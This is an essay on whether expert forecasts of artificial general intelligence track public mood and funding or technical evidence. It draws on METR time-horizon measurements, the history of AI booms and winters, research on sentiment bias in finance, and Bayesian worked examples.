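# Do expert AI forecasts follow cultural and economic mood?

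## What forecasts, mood and technical evidence mean here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Since the 1950s, researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have published estimates of when it will arrive. During 2025 many forecasters moved their dates for AGI later, and in early 2026 many of the same people moved them earlier again. *what the hell happened with agi timelines*, an essay from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and follows AI closely, asked whether the move to later dates was just "swings in vibes and mood". It offered technical reasons for the move, without much confidence in them, and needed an update within weeks because opinion had swung back.

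Funding for AI, the share prices of technology companies and public feeling about machines have risen and fallen several times over the field's seventy-year history. If expert forecasts rose and fell with them, the experts may have been influenced by the public mood, or they may have been responding to the same facts as everybody else.

### Timelines and risk estimates

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters usually give it as one year, the year by which they think the event is 50% likely, but that year summarises a probability distribution. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 30% by 2035, 50% by 2042 and 75% by 2070. The median of this forecast is 2042. The single most likely year may be much earlier, and the average is usually later, because the distribution has a long tail of later dates. The AI Futures Project,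 a group that publishes detailed timelines, attributes the tail in its own forecasts partly to slower growth in computing power and human research labour in later years.

The flatter the curve, the further the median date moves when a forecaster learns something. In the example, the probability rises by about three percentage points a year around the middle, so evidence worth six extra points brings the median forward by two years. If the curve rose by only one point a year, the same evidence would bring it forward by six. A modest change of belief can therefore change the date a lot, and the most uncertain forecasters tend to have the least stable medians. Some forecasters avoid this problem by fixing the year and stating the probability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), for example, gave a 35% to 65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI better than top human experts at virtually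 all tasks would arrive before 2028.

Forecasts also define their target differently, so a date means little without its definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In its 2023 survey, the median answer was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also depends on the economy adopting the machines.

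A risk estimate is a stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Risk estimates and timelines can change independently. A researcher who sees a safety method fail may raise their risk estimate without changing when they expect AGI, and one who expects AGI sooner may also think it will be easier to control.

### Where the forecasts come from

Public statements get the most attention and are the hardest to score. In January 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." The statement includes no date, probability or definition of AGI, and Altman runs a company that has to raise money.

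Everyone in a survey answers the same question. In repeated surveys such as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run since 2016, the organisers draw a new sample each time, so the median can change because people changed their minds or because different people answered. In a panel, the same people answer each time, so researchers can directly observe a revision, meaning the change between one person's successive forecasts of the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025, with more than 300 experts, about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people selected for exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

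Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine the predictions of whoever chooses to take part, and participants can update their forecasts at any time. The platforms are therefore more useful for finding out when opinion shifted than whose opinion shifted.

Quantitative models depend on the judgement of the people who choose their inputs, even though they look the most independent of mood because they calculate a date from data on computing power or test results. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which describes an alternative with eight, reports that a single assumption in the larger model, about whether growth in AI capability itself speeds up, could shift the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Forecasters' impressions can also change the inputs. In the AI Futures Project's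 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut his estimate of the capability needed for automated coding to a third of its earlier value because a newly released model had impressed him. The model's abilities were technical evidence, but the size of the adjustment was a matter of judgement and could have reflected mood.

### Three ways to measure mood

Mood here means shared optimism, pessimism or alarm about AI or the economy. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from funding, market sentiment, public opinion and the tone of the news.

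Funding is the easiest measure of mood to count, because governments publish their grants, and investors and companies disclose much of what they spend. But it lags behind opinion, since agencies commit money years ahead and data centres take time to build. Sarma and colleagues regard capital investment as a legitimate input to a forecast, because it consists of informed bets by people with something to lose. If they are right, a surge in spending is only weak evidence of euphoria.

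Market sentiment is investors' optimism or pessimism beyond what earnings and other fundamentals justify. To measure it, an analyst must first decide what AI companies should be worth, which depends on the disputed question of how far AI will advance. Fundamentals can also grow faster than optimists expect. At the start of 2025, a group of forecasters who were bullish on AI expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue. 80,000 Hours reports that the companies reached $30 billion, almost five times their starting level. That growth was a reason to doubt that sentiment alone explained the year's high valuations. Share prices also respond to interest rates, and for years several of the leading AI developers had no publicly traded shares.

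Polls and news tone are the closest to what people usually mean by "mood", but they are the crudest of the three measures. Pollsters ask about AI at irregular intervals and change the wording of their questions, and the answers often concern jobs or chatbots more than AGI. Scoring the language of news articles gives a continuous series, but it mixes stories about medical discoveries with stories about copyright suits, and a spectacle can dominate it. In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew public attention with more than a million agents. Security researchers then found that people had directed much of the activity. Sarma and colleagues use the episode to show how easily talk about AI gets ahead of the evidence.

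Public mood may also be the wrong mood to measure. 80,000 Hours describes a common belief among journalists and academics in 2025 that progress had more or less stopped, but this belief hardly affected the debate among people who forecast AGI. People in different moods can also make similar forecasts. An investor who expects AGI soon may be elated, while Lifland and colleagues also expect it soon but want companies to pause.

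### Technical evidence and the time horizon

Technical evidence means observations of what AI systems can do and of the inputs behind them, such as computing power. Test scores are the usual form, but models soon reach the top score on any one test, which makes long comparisons difficult. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, devised a measure called the time horizon that spans many years of models. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Timeline forecasters now rely heavily on this measure.

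Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built it in three steps. They timed skilled professionals on most of a set of 170 tasks, chiefly in software. In one, the worker writes a short program that converts data files from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from examples; people took 56 minutes. The researchers then had AI models attempt each task about eight times. Finally they fitted a curve for each model:

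p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. On this curve, a model with a horizon of 56 minutes has an even chance at the file-conversion task, a better chance at shorter tasks and a worse chance at longer ones. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

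A model's time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. Performance also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In the original study, horizons at 80% success were between a quarter and a sixth as long as those at 50%. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack.

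Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that increasing the time horizon from three minutes to thirty is much easier for AI than increasing it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a plausible systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

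The best models have also become too capable for the tasks to measure them well. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. By then METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Forecasters must decide how much weight to give the rising curve and how much to give such failures, and mood can influence that decision even when nobody disputes the data.

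### Booms and winters, 1956 to 2026

Artificial intelligence took its name and its first leaders from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and many of those leaders predicted machines as intelligent as people within a generation. Governments funded the research until it received disappointing reviews, from the American committee ALPAC on machine translation in 1966 and from the mathematician James Lighthill in Britain in 1973. The resulting cuts led to the first AI winter, a deep fall in funding and interest. Funding returned in the early 1980s, when Japan's fifth generation computer project alarmed other governments and the United States began its own Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Department of Defense spent $1 billion. A second winter began at the end of that decade and lasted into the 1990s. Recovery was slow until 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition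 contest by a wide margin and companies began to invest heavily. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 turned that growth into the field's largest boom, which was still under way at the end of 2026.

### Why a correlation settles little

Forecasts and mood could move together even if mood never influenced a forecast. One reason is that a technical result can change both. In early November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward and named that estimate as the biggest single reason, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected several other forecasters' revisions in response to it. Newsroom America reported that the same estimate set off fears of AI that improves itself, and also mentioned Anthropic's recent and very large public offering of shares. A chart could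 therefore show timelines shortening as alarm and market enthusiasm rose, but it would not show whether mood had influenced the forecasts. The forecasters cite the METR report, though this is not conclusive either, since people can give technical reasons for a change that the general excitement made easier.

Forecasts can also influence funding. In 1984, the AI researchers Roger Schank and John McDermott warned of a coming AI winter in which pessimism among researchers would spread to the press, lead to a severe cut in funding and finally end serious research. Sarma and colleagues see something similar in the present boom, where influential models of AI progress increasingly shape expectations and investment. A forecast that AGI is near can therefore help raise money that is later mistaken for the cause of the forecast.

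The people answering can change as well. Imagine a survey of 100 researchers in which 40 expect AGI by 2040 and 60 expect it after 2060. A boom then draws 50 newcomers into the field, who all expect it by 2040. When the next survey covers all 150, the median falls from after 2060 to before 2040, although nobody has changed their mind. The same can happen on forecasting platforms whenever AI is in the news. Panels are less affected, but people drop out of them, and those who stay may be the most interested.

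The most informative episodes are therefore those in which mood and technical evidence diverge. Sarma and colleagues list tighter credit and public backlash among the possible causes of another AI winter. Either could cut funding while the technology kept improving, so forecasts made during such a winter would be very useful for studying this question.

### Three explanations and what would count against them

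One explanation is that expert forecasts mostly follow mood and money. If forecasts held steady through a large swing in funding or share prices that came without technical news, that would count against it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters expected too little progress over 18 months of boom. This suggests that experts weren't carried away by excitement, but it is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because forecasts can move with the mood and still predict too little progress on average.

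A rival explanation is that forecasts mostly follow technical evidence. Large forecast revisions while measured progress stayed on trend would count against this explanation.

Forecasts may also depend mostly on how the question is worded and who answers it. Evidence against this would be a panel whose members, when asked an identical question again, all revised their forecasts in the same direction by more than the usual gap between wordings.

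## The case that forecasts follow mood and money

Two main groups argue that AI forecasts follow mood and money. Scholars of hype study how promises about a technology attract investment, and they see predicted dates for AGI as such promises. The other critics are members of the AI risk community who think many of their colleagues hold short timelines for poor reasons. Both groups can make their case without accusing forecasters of lying, because psychologists and economists have found several ways in which honest judgements change with feelings and prices.

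### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues most directly, in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, that predicted dates for AGI often shift because of the state of funding or a company's wish to stay ahead of its rivals. Ordinary hype concerns a product that is due soon and tends to end in disappointment. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some vague future time. Nobody can check that promise in the present, so excitement and investment can last much longer.

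According to this argument, the forecast date must be close enough to justify investing now and far enough away that nobody has to deliver yet. Venture capitalists, who fund young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously, encourage founders to overpromise, and their investment then makes the promises more believable. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, at that time the largest funding round for a private technology startup. A vague definition of AGI also helps sustain such promises. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a financial test for AGI, at least $100 billion in profits, so by that test a forecast of AGI is partly a forecast of earnings.

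Belsunces Gonçalves lists statements by industry leaders as evidence. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean five and a half years or eleven. A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AGI could come as early as 2026 or much later. In June 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it would begin to happen in 2030.

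The list shows that leaders give different and often vague dates, but it doesn't show that the dates follow funding. The statements come from four people and concern different targets, and Belsunces Gonçalves does not compare them with a record of funding rounds. Legg's forecast fits the argument poorly because he made it before the boom that began in 2012, yet his date falls within the range the others gave after more than a decade of heavy investment. But Legg had recently helped found a company that needed investors, so he had a reason to sound optimistic even then.

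### Deference

Some writers on internet forums about AI risk argue that even informed people with nothing to sell appear to agree mostly because they adopt one another's impressions, and that a few industry leaders set those impressions. The leaders profit from excitement. They are also an unusual sample, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to try to build it. These critics add that nobody has published a strong argument for being confident in short timelines.

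One reply is that people form most of their beliefs this way when they can't easily check the facts, and that it often works. The critics answer that it works badly here because the evidence is thin and the incentives to exaggerate are large. They also say the stakes are high, since funders dismiss research into enhancing human intelligence on the grounds that AGI will arrive first.

A small calculation shows how deference can mislead an observer. Suppose ten forecasters all privately expect AGI in 2045, and each publishes a date halfway between their private view and the group's average:

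x = ½v + ½m

Here x is a forecaster's published date, v is their private view and m is the average of all ten published dates. One forecaster now changes their private view to 2035, while the other nine learn nothing new. Once everyone has adjusted, all ten publish earlier dates than before. The one who changed their view publishes 2039.5 (the middle of 2039), and the other nine publish 2044.5.

If all ten forecasters have equal influence, the average is 2044 whether or not anybody defers, because deference spreads one person's change among them without increasing its effect on the average. A change by a famous forecaster has more effect. If that forecaster counts for half of the average that everybody follows, the nine others move to 2042.5, and the plain average of the ten published dates falls from 2045 to 2042, a shift of three years instead of one.

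| How the ten forecasters behave | Date from the one who changed | Date from each of the other nine | Average of all ten | Median of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody defers | 2035 | 2045 | 2044 | 2045 |
| Each gives half weight to the plain average | 2039.5 | 2044.5 | 2044 | 2044.5 |
| Each gives half weight to an average in which the one who changed counts for half | 2037.5 | 2042.5 | 2042 | 2042.5 |

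This kind of deference may be sensible. If the famous forecaster works at a leading AI company and has seen an unreleased model, following them brings the whole group closer to the truth. But the published dates would look the same if the forecaster were only reacting to temporary excitement.

### Feelings and wishes

In a classic experiment published in 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had participants read a short newspaper-style report of a tragic event, then estimate how often various misfortunes happen. The report raised their estimates for many kinds of risk, and by about as much for unrelated risks as for similar ones. A happy story lowered the estimates by a comparable amount. The participants seem to have been influenced by their mood rather than by the report as evidence, since evidence about a fire would be expected to affect estimates for fires most.

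This bears most directly on risk estimates, since the participants judged how common bad events were and did not predict dates. Applying it to timelines requires assuming that forecasters see AGI as a threat, so that alarm makes AGI seem more likely to come soon.

Experts' wishes can also bias their forecasts. In a Delphi study, the organisers question a panel of experts over several rounds and show them the group's answers in between. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six such studies. Participants gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted, and lower probabilities to those they didn't, than to developments they felt neutral about. The bias shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear.

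Feedback from a group probably helps most when its members want different things, because their biases then pull in opposite directions. Ecken and colleagues warn about panels whose members share a strong wish. A panel of researchers who have all spent their careers hoping to build AGI might be an example. But expectations could also shape desires, since people may choose to work on a technology because they already think it will succeed.

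Wishful thinking doesn't explain why some forecasters who fear AGI still expect it soon, such as Lifland and colleagues, who want companies to pause. It should lead them to predict later dates. Supporters of the mood explanation can reply that fear makes these forecasters predict earlier dates. But if both hope and fear can shorten timelines, almost any revision during a boom will seem to confirm the explanation, unless its supporters say beforehand which feeling should move which group.

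### Extrapolating from recent gains

The best measurements of how expectations follow recent events come from the stock market. Greenwood and Shleifer (2012), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, combined six surveys covering 1963 to 2011, whose subjects included private investors, the chief financial officers of large American companies and the writers of investment newsletters. They then estimated the equation

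E = a + bR + cP + dZ + u

where E is how much people expect shares to return, R is the return over the previous twelve months, P is the level of share prices and Z stands for economic conditions such as unemployment. The letter u covers whatever remains unexplained, and a, b, c and d are the numbers to estimate.

Recent returns and the price level accounted for about 40% of the variation in expectations on average. Earnings growth, unemployment and interest rates explained almost nothing more once Greenwood and Shleifer had included those two. After a year in which prices rose 20%, people in the Gallup survey expected returns to be about 2.1 percentage points higher over the following year. Greenwood and Shleifer estimated that the expected return in that survey peaked at 14.27% in January 2000, just before the dot-com crash. Their estimate was lowest, at 3.9%, in February 2009, a month before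 prices began a long recovery.

High expectations tended to come before low returns, weakly over one year and more clearly over three. Despite their professional knowledge, the financial officers gave answers that rose and fell closely with those of the Gallup investors (a correlation of 0.77). The respondents also seem to have believed their survey answers, because money flowed into share funds when expectations were high.

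An AI forecaster who extrapolates in this way would predict an earlier date for AGI after a run of impressive models and a later one after a few dull ones. But extrapolation isn't necessarily a mistake in AI. When people bid up a share without any improvement in the company, later buyers pay more for the same profits and can expect a lower return. Rapid progress in AI does not slow later progress in that way, and a long trend may continue. To support the mood explanation, one would have to show that forecasters overreact by giving the last few months more weight than the longer record justifies.

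### Professional forecasters and market sentiment

Stock analysts resemble AI experts more closely than ordinary investors do, because they are specialists who publish forecasts of events they can't control. *Investor Sentiment and Analysts' Earnings Forecast Errors* (Hribar and McInnis, 2012) compared errors in analysts' forecasts of one-year-ahead earnings and long-term growth with changes in investor sentiment, using more than 646,000 monthly observations from August 1983 to December 2006. When sentiment was high, analysts became relatively more optimistic about companies that are hard to value, chiefly those that were small, young, unprofitable or volatile, or that paid no dividends.

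Analysts overestimated earnings in every month of the period, so sentiment changed only the size of their error. Mood could likewise change the size of the underestimate that Todd found in AI forecasts.

In a University of Iowa press release by Tom Snee, Hribar's explanation is that analysts fall back on the general feeling in the market when they have little information about a company. "Analysts rarely say they don't know," he said. UCLA Anderson Review describes other research that found a similar pattern. Analysts were especially optimistic about companies with the weakest credit ratings, whose results are often hard to predict. This may be the best argument for extending the finding to AI, because the date of AGI is harder to estimate than the earnings of almost any company, and forecasters have no earlier AGI to learn from.

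Rising sentiment could reflect good economic news, in which case analysts would be right to respond to it. *Do investor expectations affect sell-side analysts' forecast bias and forecast accuracy?* (Walther and Willis, 2013) therefore separated the part of surveyed consumer expectations that economic conditions could explain from the part they couldn't. Analysts' quarterly forecasts were most optimistic and least accurate when the unexplained part was high. The effect was weaker where company managers had published long-range forecasts. If AI experts behave similarly, mood should affect them less when they have good technical data directly relevant to the question.

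Managers were biased too, despite having better information. Hurwitz (2018), in *Investor sentiment and management earnings forecast bias*, found that managers' annual forecasts for their own companies became more optimistic as investor sentiment rose, and were more pessimistic when sentiment was low than in normal times. Managers gain nothing by lowering a share price that is already depressed, so Hurwitz concluded that the bias was probably unintentional. The heads of AI companies are in a similar position, since they have private knowledge of their own models and are constantly exposed to investors' enthusiasm.

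### Contagious stories

Robert Shiller, an economist who won a Nobel Prize for work on asset prices, thinks that popular stories help to cause booms and recessions. Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, compares their spread to an epidemic, and the basic epidemic model shows what that implies:

dI/dt = cSI − rI

I is the share of people currently passing the story on, and the left side of the equation is how fast that share grows. S is the share who have not yet picked up the story, c is how contagious it is, and r is the rate at which people lose interest. The story spreads as long as cS is greater than r. It begins to fade once too few new listeners remain, even if nothing has disproved it. If talk of imminent AGI spread like this, forecast timelines could shorten and then lengthen without any technical news.

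In slides published by LSE (2019), Shiller notes that a story can be more or less contagious depending on what other stories are circulating. Talk of AGI might therefore spread faster alongside stories about lost jobs or a technological race with China.

Shiller admits that nobody has run a controlled experiment showing that stories cause economic fluctuations, and that the economy may be shaping the stories instead. Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry used software to identify the stories that companies adopt. In the abstract of their working paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The macroeconomics of narratives* (2024), they report that optimistic stories spread from company to company. They attribute 19% of the variation in economic output to such stories, but that figure depends on their model of the economy. Their most useful result for AI is that managers act on this optimism, with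 companies expanding after they adopt the stories, even though the stories do not predict how well those companies will later do.

People can also use technology to explain events that had other causes. Journalists called the 1957–58 downturn the "Automation Recession" and blamed factory machines, but later accounts treated it as an ordinary dip in the business cycle (Fortune, 2026). Shiller fears that people are making the same mistake about AI and the slow job market of 2026.

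### Incentives

Forecasters may also have reasons to say something other than what they believe. An early date helps a company founder raise money and recruit staff. It can also help an AI safety organisation, because donors give more readily to urgent causes. The head of a company facing regulation may prefer to make dangerous systems sound distant, and a researcher whose approach competes with language models gains if people think language models will stall. Concern for their reputations also pulls forecasters towards the consensus, since a mistake that everybody made damages a career less than a mistake made alone.

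Research on stock analysts suggests that deliberate distortion matters less than one might expect. Hribar and McInnis judged that the bias they measured was unlikely to be strategic. Glover, a researcher quoted by BYU News, calls it "nonsense" that analysts inflate forecasts to please company managers. A company's share price usually falls when it misses a forecast, so an inflated forecast doesn't help its managers. But analysts do have another motive to inflate forecasts, because optimism brings in trading commissions for the brokers who employ them.

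Glover's argument is much weaker for AI. A company reports its earnings within months, and everyone can see whose forecast was wrong. Someone who predicts AGI in ten years may have raised money, sold a company and retired before anyone can check, especially if the definition of AGI is vague. Incentives are therefore likely to distort founders' public statements more than analysts' forecasts. They have less influence on a researcher's anonymous survey answers, because the researcher earns nothing from predicting a particular date.

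### From other fields to AI

None of these researchers studied AI forecasters. Johnson and Tversky's participants were ordinary people judging familiar dangers, and the analysts were mostly predicting earnings a few months or a year ahead. The people in Greenwood and Shleifer's surveys were predicting prices, which depend partly on what other people believe. Enthusiasm doesn't directly change whether a given AI model can complete a task, although it can attract funding for a better model.

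Some of the differences suggest that mood should matter more in AI. Forecasters rarely find out whether they were right, so they have little chance to correct a bias, and they also lack information, which is what made analysts rely on sentiment. Other differences suggest that mood should matter less. Many AI forecasters follow test results closely and publish their reasoning, and some have no financial interest in the answer.

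The size of the effect is also unknown, because nobody has measured how many percentage points, if any, a boom adds to the average expert's forecast. Even a small effect could visibly change timelines. In the first section's example, six extra percentage points of probability brought the median date forward by two years. The finance research makes it plausible that mood could shift dates by months or a few years, but it gives much less support to the idea that mood alone could move a forecast from 2060 to 2030.

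### What the position predicts

If forecasts mostly follow mood and money, experts should predict earlier dates during booms and later dates during slumps, even in periods without important technical results. They should also revise their forecasts after funding or share prices change. Greenwood and Shleifer got similar results whether they measured investors' recent experience over three months or over two years, so the delay could be short or fairly long.

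If forecasters extrapolate, their forecasts should be boldest near the top of a boom and then reverse. A reversal without new technical evidence would be hard to explain as rational revision. If deference is strong, less prominent forecasters should follow prominent ones within weeks, and the group's predicted dates should cluster. The analyst research implies that forecasts will swing more on vague, distant questions, such as the year of AGI, than on next year's score in a particular test.

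Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as "perpetually positioned as just beyond reach". This implies a different pattern, where the forecast date slips by about a year every year, with or without a boom. Someone who said 2030 in 2025 would say 2035 in 2030.

Public mood and investment can also move in different directions. Fortune reported that 70% of Americans in a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. Investment in AI remained enormous. Forecasters who followed investment through that year should have moved their dates earlier. The position implies no clear prediction for forecasters who followed the public's mood, because people who fear for their jobs may dread powerful AI or may just be gloomy about the economy.

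## The case that forecasts follow technical evidence

People who think forecasts follow technical evidence do not take it as a sign of bias when forecasts, investment and public feeling move together, because a surprising technical result should move all three.

Economists have similarly disagreed about why consumer confidence helps to predict economic activity far into the future. Optimism might cause growth by making people spend, or consumers might notice early signs of growth that would have happened anyway. In *Information, Animal Spirits, and the Meaning of Innovations in Consumer Confidence*, Barsky and Sims (2009) compared what happened after surprise changes in confidence with the predictions of a standard economic model. They found little evidence that shifts in mood strongly affected the economy. The surprise changes mostly reflected information about future productivity, although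 in the version published in 2012 they concluded that mood and noise also contributed. Excitement about AI could likewise be a rough measure of technical progress, but the analogy is limited because households answering a confidence survey have little in common with a few hundred AI specialists.

### One surprising result

A hypothetical forecaster at the end of 2026 is unsure whether progress toward AGI will be fast or slow. If progress is fast, AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2027 to 2036. If it is slow, AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2037 to 2076. The forecaster gives fast progress a 30% chance. The probability that AGI has arrived is therefore 30% by the end of 2036 and rises by 1.75 percentage points a year after that, reaching 50% in 2048.

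An AI company then announces a result that had a 60% chance of happening by now if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the old odds by the ratio of those two chances:

new odds = (30 / 70) × (60 / 20) = 9 / 7

Odds of nine to seven are a probability of 9/16, or about 56%. The chance that AGI has arrived now grows by 5.6 points a year from 2027 and passes 50% in 2035. The forecaster's median date has moved 13 years earlier in an afternoon. Anyone who saw only the two dates might mistake the change for panic. The average arrival date moves about half as far, from mid-2049 to late 2042. The median moves further because the forecaster gave so little probability to each year of the late 2030s and 2040s.

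A published median can also hide an overreaction. Suppose the forecaster had raised the probability of the fast hypothesis from 30% to 80%. Only a result more than nine times as likely if that hypothesis is true as if it is false would justify such a change. Yet the median would be 2033, just two years earlier than the justified one. An observer would need the forecaster's probabilities as well as the date to see the mistake.

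Test results can be evidence about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores for 2025 than people who expected it later, so high scores should favour the earlier dates. But a forecaster may expect high scores and still think that models will struggle with ordinary jobs for decades. For that forecaster, high scores are about equally likely whether HLMI comes early or late, so they should barely change the forecast. Two rational experts can therefore respond quite differently to the same results.

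### Why the expected revision is zero

Before the announcement, the forecaster can work out how each outcome would change the forecast. The chance of seeing the result is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 32%. If it doesn't appear, the probability of the fast hypothesis falls to about 18% and the median moves to 2052. A 32% chance of rising to 56% and a 68% chance of falling to 18% average out to about 30%, the forecaster's starting probability.

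This holds for any hypothesis H and any possible evidence E. If P(H | E) means the probability of H once E has happened, the average of the later probabilities is

P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

= P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this rule in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and illustrated it with witch trials. If the accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had kept her there. A forecaster who moves a predicted date earlier after an impressive model, and would also have done so after a disappointing one, is reasoning the same way.

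The rule applies only to the average revision, so a forecaster may still know which direction is more likely. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an analyst who can't tell whether a process succeeds exactly half the time or at some unknown rate, and who initially thinks the two equally likely. Five successes in a row raise the probability of the unknown rate to 84%. A sixth success, which the analyst now expects with 80% probability, would raise the 84% to about 90%, while a failure would cut it to about 60%. The rise is smaller than the fall but more likely, so the average revision is zero.

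The rule doesn't hold exactly for medians. In the AGI example, the probability-weighted average of the two possible new medians is about a year earlier than the current median, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. Since people usually publish timelines as medians, a small predictable shift in them doesn't prove bias.

### Alarm that people could have foreseen

Many people became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4 in 2023. That was reasonable if the model surprised them, but Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argued that it was not reasonable for people who had already expected such models. Anyone who expects better AI to alarm them should be more worried now, with a discount for the chance that better AI never arrives.

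In Carlsmith's example, someone thinks GPT-6, which was hypothetical at the time, has an 80% chance of being "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But a model that doesn't exist yet has little effect on people's feelings, so the same person may guess today that a scary smart GPT-6 would only raise their estimate to 20%, which gives 18% overall. When the model arrives and is scary smart, their estimate jumps to 50%.

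Carlsmith uses a bet to show that this is inconsistent. Today the person agrees to sell a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. The ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, and they expect to value it at $20 by then. Once they have seen the model, they value the ticket at $50 but still have to sell it for $30.

The same reasoning limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. A person should never give more than a 1/x chance to their own estimate rising x-fold. Someone whose estimate is 1% should give at most a 50% chance to it ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to it reaching 10%. If they gave a tenfold rise a 20% chance, their average future estimate would be at least 2%, twice the present one.

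Carlsmith had broken the rule himself in a 2021 report, which gave a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. These figures implied a risk of about 8% once such systems existed. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that when facing them, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

Carlsmith's essay explains how forecasters ought to behave, but it is poor evidence that they do. He describes feeling shaken by new models even though he had expected them intellectually. He had studied the subject for years, so other experts' risk estimates probably also reflect some delayed alarm.

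Carlsmith's argument also assumes that his later, more frightened self is the better judge. People with a phobia of flying know that a crash will seem more likely once they board, and Carlsmith agrees that they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. He thinks AI is different because his future self will have seen far more evidence, but he calls this a judgement call. Someone who thinks forecasts follow mood would say that trying a startling new model could raise his estimate through fear, as boarding a plane does for someone with the phobia.

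### Steady drift

A forecast can be rational even if it falls a little every day. A reader's comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an analysis of data from the forecasting platform, gives an example. Someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, and the question is whether a zero will come up. The probability is about 65% at the start. If no zero comes up, it falls to 61% after one day, 57% after two, 41% after five and 10% after nine. Starting at a lower figure would have been a mistake, because the first roll had a 10% chance of raising the probability to 100% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 61%, which averages 65%.

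A year without much news should slightly lower the forecast probability of AGI by a fixed date, while a breakthrough may raise it a lot.

A constant yearly chance of AGI could also explain why the predicted date never gets closer, even if forecasters aren't trying to keep investors interested. If AGI has a 3.5% chance of arriving in each year, the 50% date is always between 19 and 20 years away. A forecaster would name a year around 2045 in 2025 and one around 2055 in 2035. Sarma and colleagues regard it as an open question whether recent timelines reflect real learning or the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. A constant yearly chance could produce that pattern, but only if the forecaster learned nothing from the years without AGI. After several decades without it, a rational person should suspect that the yearly chance is below 3.5%.

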